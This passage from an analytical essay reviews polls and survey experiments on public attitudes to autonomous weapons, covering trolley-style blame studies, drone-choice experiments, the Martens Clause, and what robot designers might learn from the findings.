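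- Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked whether military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill a target. Some 73% said yes and 12% said no. The group campaigns on AI policy, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had Morning Consult survey 2,200 adults on 6–8 March.

These polls don't show whether opposition has grown or shrunk since Carpenter's poll, because Carpenter asked about using the weapons, Gallup about developing them and ITIF about deploying them. A person could consistently support development and oppose use. Both 2026 polls also took place while the dispute was in the news, so respondents may have been expressing a view of the Pentagon or Anthropic as much as of the weapons.

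Most people have probably given the subject little thought. In September 2026 the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov released a poll on the American military's use of AI in the war with Iran. According to Mother Jones, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about it, almost two-thirds had heard "only a little" and four in ten "nothing at all". Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be wrong or describe a different group. Either way, few Americans knew much about how their military was using AI when pollsters asked what it should be allowed to do.

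### Asking about a ban and asking about ability

Nearly all the later questions are about whether states should develop, use or ban autonomous weapons, and whether a human must approve each killing. An engineer who wants to build an acceptable robot needs to know other things, such as how often it may be wrong, whether it must always warn first, and what it should do when it is unsure. Moshkina and Arkin's questions about standards, refusal and emotions were closer to what the engineer needs than those in any later national poll, but pollsters have rarely repeated them.

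The closest recent question comes from ITIF's February poll, in which 75% of Americans said that AI is not yet reliable enough and 79% wanted a human to make the final decision. The word "yet" matters because people who would tell a pollster that they want a ban may have different reasons. Some may oppose autonomous weapons today because they make too many mistakes, but accept them once tests show that they make fewer than soldiers. Others may reject them however accurate they become.

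A pollster could separate these people by describing a robot that shoots the wrong person half as often as a trained soldier and asking whether it should guard the gate. The pollster could then ask those who say no whether any error rate would change their minds. Survey experiments that vary the scenario come closer to this than ordinary polls do. The answers would show what people expect of a robot, but engineers would still have to find out whether anyone can build it.

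### The public conscience

Campaigners have legal as well as political reasons to care about polls. The Martens Clause dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under it, when no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by principles drawn from established custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that many people find killing by machine shocking, and that states should take this into account when they apply the clause.

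At the 2014 talks in Geneva, supporters of autonomous weapons argued that existing law was already sufficient and left no gap for the clause to fill. Even where the clause applies, a weapon doesn't become illegal just because a majority of people oppose it. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but it didn't rule that public horror was enough to outlaw them.

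The dispute over polls is about what they measure. According to Good Authority's summary, opponents of a ban say public opinion is too fickle, divided and easy to manipulate to serve as a legal standard, and may rest on self-interest or hype. Carpenter, who presented her poll at the Geneva talks, took no side on how much weight the clause deserves. She argued that if diplomats appeal to the public conscience, researchers can measure it and use people's stated reasons to check whether it rests on moral principle.

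Her results count against the charge of hype, since very few opponents mentioned a robot uprising and the most common themes in their comments included humanity, moral conscience and civilians. The Ipsos results also stayed fairly steady over several years. But the Gallup poll supports the charge of self-interest, since support rose by 14 points when respondents considered that a rival might have the same weapons.

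Carpenter's division between principle and interest is also open to question. She counted the wish to protect American troops as self-interest and concern for foreign civilians as humanitarian. But someone who wants a robot to guard a gate so that no soldier has to die there may also be following their conscience. If so, there is public conscience on both sides, and counting comments can't settle which side should prevail.

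Her sample was also entirely American, as she acknowledged, while the clause presumably refers to all of humanity. Governments' votes at the United Nations are another measure and cover far more of the world, and they have heavily favoured negotiating rules. But governments consider their alliances and arms industries when they vote, so their votes are at least as open to the charge of self-interest as poll answers.

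The most common objection in Carpenter's poll, that machines can't judge situations as people do, is partly a prediction about technology, and tests could show it to be false. The people who gave it would then have to decide whether they had any other objection. Those who called killing by machine "just wrong" would have no reason to change their minds. A lawyer who relies on the public conscience to justify a permanent ban needs to know how many people are in this second group, and a poll that asks only whether people want a ban doesn't measure this.

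## How people judge robots and humans who use force

A poll can show that most people would rather have a human guard than an armed robot at the depot gate, but a survey experiment can more easily show whether fear of mistakes is the reason. Researchers would describe the gate to all participants in the same words, but would also tell a randomly chosen half that the robot makes fewer mistakes than a trained soldier. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics and attitudes to machines. If many more people in the informed group chose the robot, the information about mistakes would almost certainly be the reason.

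Psychologists have used this method to study how people judge a robot or a human who has already acted, and political scientists have used it to study when people would choose to use a robot.

### The runaway train

*Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), by the psychologist Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and three colleagues, reported two experiments with 316 participants. The participants read about a coal mine train that has lost its brakes and is about to kill the four miners on board. A repairman can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. For some participants, an advanced repair robot replaced the repairman.

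Participants expected the robot more strongly than the repairman to sacrifice one miner for four. In the second experiment they learned what the repairman or robot had decided, and said whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame it deserved, from 0 to 100. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give the results:

| | Repairman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Called switching the train wrong | 49% | 13% |
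| Called leaving it alone wrong | 15% | 30% |
| Average blame for switching | 60 | 40 |
| Average blame for leaving it alone | 12 | 29 |

Participants blamed the robot more than the repairman for letting four people die, and less for switching the train and killing one. But they still blamed the robot somewhat more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, so the results don't show that they wanted a robot that only counts lives.

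As in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, nobody in the mine is attacking anyone, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people would judge the gate robot for shooting an attacker. It is more relevant to a shot that stops the attacker but may also kill someone in the queue.

### How far the result holds

Scheutz and Malle tried a changed version of the story on 199 people. In this version, the train slowed down by hitting the lone miner, so his death was the means of saving the others, like the stampede that fails the doctrine of double effect. The difference between human and robot almost disappeared. Switching the train seemed wrong to 39% of those who first judged the repairman and 33% of those who first judged the robot. Leaving it alone seemed wrong to 14% and 18%, respectively. Average blame was 41.6 points for switching and 21.5 for leaving the train alone, with no significant difference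 between the repairman and the robot.

Perhaps people are more willing to let a robot cause a death as a side effect, but hold robots and humans to the same standard when the death is a means of saving others. The comparison can't establish this, because the new story also emphasized the four miners being saved more than the original did. Scheutz and Malle acknowledge this problem and add that some readers of the original story may have thought the collision itself slowed the train. Only about fifty people judged each combination of agent and decision, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

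Each participant then judged the other agent in the same situation. Of those who judged the repairman first, 14% called his failure to act wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that failed to act. Scheutz and Malle suggest that thinking about a passive machine leads people to expect more of a human. If so, deploying robots beside soldiers may also change how the public judges the soldiers.

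The same research group kept testing the result, and in 2016 it reported that people judged a mechanical-looking robot, but not a humanoid one, differently from a human. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), Malle and Scheutz concluded that people impose the same norms on artificial agents as on humans when asked how each should decide. In 2025 Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published thirteen studies of such dilemmas with 7,670 participants. The norms were again broadly similar, but one difference in blame remained: people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person for several. The researchers suggested that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice, though they called their evidence for this mixed.

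Medical experiments have also found that people judge machines more harshly than humans in some cases but not in others. In eight studies with 5,837 participants, people approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support or carried out active euthanasia.

The remaining difference is awkward for designs, such as Arkin's governor, that hold fire when it is unclear whether force is justified. If the man at the gate turns out to have a grenade and kills people in the queue, the public may blame a robot for waiting even if it would excuse a soldier who froze.

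### A missile, a child and a chain of command

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, replaces the coal mine dilemma with a military one modelled on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on their compound, but the strike would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI program must decide whether to launch the missile or cancel the strike. Each of 720 participants read about one agent and one decision, then judged the decision and explained their judgement.

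Many participants denied that the machine could act wrongly, for example by writing that it was "merely programmed". Malle and colleagues found such comments from 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone, and excluded these people from the analysis. They excluded nobody from the pilot's group for this reason, which partly undoes the random assignment. Malle and colleagues reply that most of the excluded people gave the machine little or no blame, so including them would lower the machine's average blame without changing how launching compares with cancelling. This is a fair defence of that comparison, but the results still describe only people who are willing to blame a machine, who were about half the sample for the drone.

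Among those who remained, only 22% called the decision they read about wrong:

| | Pilot | AI or drone |
|---|---|---|
| Called launching wrong | 15% | 28% |
| Called cancelling wrong | 26% | 20% |

Blame followed the same pattern. Compared with launching, cancelling added about 14 points more to the pilot's blame than to the machines'. In a second study of 549 people, which compared the pilot only with the AI, the difference was about 19 points. These effects are statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation or less.

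In two further studies, Malle and colleagues tested whether people thought the pilot had a stronger duty to launch than the AI or the drone. They asked participants what the agent should do before telling them what it did. Participants chose launching in 83% of cases for the pilot, 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone, so they saw the duty as much the same for all three.

Malle and colleagues propose instead that people accept different justifications for humans and machines. A pilot who launches is carrying out a decision his commanders approved, which partly excuses him for endangering the child. A pilot who cancels is defying them, so he gets more blame. People don't readily think of a machine as a member of a hierarchy, so how much they blame it depends less on whether it obeys.

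A third study, with 556 participants, tested this by varying how independent the pilot and the drone were. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. Both changes fit the explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it. The drop in extra blame narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The change in the drone-pilot difference was inferred by comparing a significant result in one study with a non-significant result in another, which doesn't establish that the two results differ.

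The strike had legal approval in this story. International law does not excuse a soldier who obeys a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and these studies don't show whether the public would excuse him. They also don't show whether people would blame a robot for refusing such an order, though 59% of respondents to the 2007 survey thought a robot should be allowed to refuse.

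### Horowitz's scenarios

Someone who blames a robot for one decision may still want the army to use it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied public support for autonomous weapons in two survey experiments published in 2016. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) explains that he wanted to know how firm the opposition in Carpenter's poll was. Some participants just gave their opinion, while others first read about a situation. Support for developing the weapons rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them rose when they would protect American troops.

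Carpenter criticised the design of Horowitz's experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She pointed out that even in its sample of online volunteers, 48% of those who read no scenario opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. She also objected that every scenario favoured the weapons. None described a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians, so the experiment could show opposition falling but not rising.

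Horowitz replied that he had chosen favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already found opposition. He argued that if people had still objected after reading that the weapons were effective and would save American lives, that would have been strong evidence of a fixed moral view. He expected unfavourable scenarios to increase opposition and thought researchers should test them. Both sides of this exchange seem right, because his results show that opposition can weaken, but they are little evidence of where opinion would settle after people heard the arguments for and against the weapons.

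They also disagree about how much opposition weakened. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people lost their moral qualms once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. Carpenter reads his data as showing that 50% remained strongly opposed even when told that the weapons were necessary and effective. That is more than the 48% who were opposed without any scenario, so the two figures probably come from different questions. If her reading is right for the question about use, many people still had qualms.

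Horowitz also noted that a question about autonomous weapons mixes opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons. A pacifist who opposes killer robots, for example, would also oppose weapons that humans control. To measure objections to autonomy alone, researchers need to offer respondents the alternative of a human-controlled weapon that would do the same job.

### Two drones over a village

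For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 US citizens in June 2022 through an online platform, with quotas for sex and party. Participants read that a UN-mandated force in Nigeria had intelligence about a suspected insurgent training camp in a village. The commander could attack it with a drone whose human pilot chose the target or with one whose computer program chose it. Either drone might hit civilians by mistake. Participants said which one the commander should use.

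Participants read randomly assigned information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report the effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the other drone, so a ratio of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Chose the autonomous drone |
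|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the human-controlled drone | 10.2 | About 61% |
| Much higher for the human-controlled drone | 1.2 (not significant) | About 66% |

The 7% comes from the published text, and the other shares are estimates based on the odds ratios. A modest advantage in accuracy raised the share of participants who chose the autonomous drone by nearly fifty percentage points. A larger advantage added little, and about a third of participants still chose the human pilot.

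The doubling in the second row suggests that some people assume an autonomous drone makes more mistakes unless they read otherwise. A separate survey supports this: its 300 respondents estimated the risk of misidentification at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-controlled one. Even those who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the human pilot, so fear of mistakes can't fully explain the preference.

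Participants had to choose between a human-piloted and an autonomous drone, which makes opinion look more extreme than it may be. When the risks are equal, someone who slightly prefers a human pilot and someone horrified by the machine give the same answer. The 87% who chose the pilot in that condition therefore include many whose preference was weak enough to give way when the machine was slightly safer. Participants also couldn't reject the strike, so choosing the autonomous drone doesn't necessarily mean approving of it.

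### Responsibility and dignity

Another group read that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This had no significant effect, but it was a weak test. The officers would be accountable whichever drone they used, so the promise gave participants no particular reason to switch to the machine.

In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to hold anyone morally responsible. So most respondents recognised something like Sparrow's responsibility gap when asked about it. But those who did were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone, and participants in the main experiment rarely mentioned responsibility when they explained their choices.

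To study dignity, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 836 of the original participants a month later how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and that an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who agreed more strongly on average were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is only a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign people to care about dignity. It also partly reflects the wording of the questions, because agreeing that only humans should kill other humans comes close to rejecting the autonomous drone.

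Many people who scored high on concern for dignity seemed willing to set it aside if the autonomous drone was even modestly safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the autonomous drone and being killed by the other drone, although 41% thought killing by computer program was less ethical. The public does feel moral unease, but most people don't express it in the terms of dignity that Asaro, Heyns and the Red Cross use.

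### Beyond one American sample

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes a later experiment that the same three researchers worked on with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of misidentification and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, since people may tolerate methods against terrorists that they would reject against soldiers. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries. The centre's summary gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't establish whether a small advantage in accuracy changes as many minds in Brazil as it did in the United States.

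The similar response across countries suggests that Americans, who are used to reading about their own drone strikes, are not the only people who judge these weapons by their results. Initial support may still differ between countries, and accuracy may not be the only thing that matters. In their nine-country survey, Jungherr and colleagues found that Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, as were people in general who favoured using military force, and improving a robot would not change either attitude.

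In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two large American surveys to examine why people were opposed. They classified people by whether they held their view as a moral conviction, and by whether their concern was the nature of the weapon or the outcome of using it. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

A moral objection to robots that use force can therefore change. Someone convinced that nobody should endanger civilians needlessly would oppose an inaccurate robot today, but the same conviction could lead them to demand an accurate one later.

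### What would change people's minds

Of the changes researchers have tested, opinion would shift most if robots posed less risk to civilians than humans do. The comparison matters more than the absolute risk. If an army announced that its gate robot had an error rate of 1%, people would have to guess the rate for human guards, and the survey of 300 people suggests that many would guess that it was lower.

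Once robots were clearly more accurate than people, further improvement would probably win over few of the remaining opponents. Some may not believe the figures, and independent tests could persuade them. Others object to a machine making the decision, and only returning it to a person would satisfy them. Promising that officers would answer for mistakes seems unlikely to win much support by itself, but holding them accountable may still be necessary for justice, whether or not the public thinks of it beforehand.

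None of these experiments varied the abilities that matter most at the gate, such as whether the robot shouts a warning before firing or how reliably it recognises surrender. Participants also weren't told which kinds of people the weapon killed by mistake. If a robot made half as many fatal mistakes as a soldier, but most of its victims were children, people might find it much less acceptable than its overall error rate suggests.

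### What a designer could take from this

A designer who wants public acceptance should plan from the start to test the robot against the people it would replace, in the same scenarios. It can take tens of thousands of trials to confirm that a robot uses force wrongly less often than soldiers do, so the evidence most likely to change people's minds is among the hardest to collect. An army may be tempted to advertise its robots as better than soldiers without having tested whether they are.

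Malle and colleagues recommend explicitly embedding a machine in a structure of social relations and norms if people are to judge it as they judge humans. For the gate robot, that could mean recording who posted it there, which orders it had and which of them it applied. The record should also include why the robot held its fire, because people may be less forgiving of a robot's inaction than of a soldier's. This would help investigators to blame the right person, but designers shouldn't treat lower blame as a goal in itself. If the robot kills a labourer because its orders were reckless, people should examine the commander's conduct rather than take comfort in the robot's obedience.

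Designers should not lower a robot's threshold for firing just because people blame robots for waiting. The participants in these studies knew how each story ended or exactly what harm each choice would cause, whereas a real robot may have only a blurred image of a man's hand.

### Choosing in a story and living with a death

People who choose a drone in a survey take its accuracy as given in the scenario. After a real strike, the army would claim that the machine was more accurate, the victims' families might dispute it, and the data could be secret. Carpenter cites research by Sarah Kreps on ordinary drones, which found that polls had inflated support by building in the assumption that strikes were legal and effective. Support dropped when those assumptions were left out, and dropped further when the questions allowed for civilian casualties.

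The participants also risked nothing. They were Americans choosing a weapon for use in a Nigerian village, and the people who might die there had no say. Even people who make such decisions may not act as they say they would in a questionnaire. A simulation requires them to act, though it still differs from war. The Australian Army Research Centre reports on a project that put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did. The results suggested that people working with an AI adviser may not always take its information into account, contrary to what most researchers in the field assume.

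Seeing a machine fail may affect people more than reading that it sometimes fails. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

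Something similar may have happened with driverless cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, and a driver died in a Tesla that was steering itself in California. The American motoring organisation AAA found afterwards that 73% of drivers were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. Other news may have contributed to the rise. But two deaths are very little evidence about how often such cars kill people compared with human drivers. An army whose robot shot a labourer could lose support just as quickly, even if its tests had been honest and the robot was safer than a soldier.
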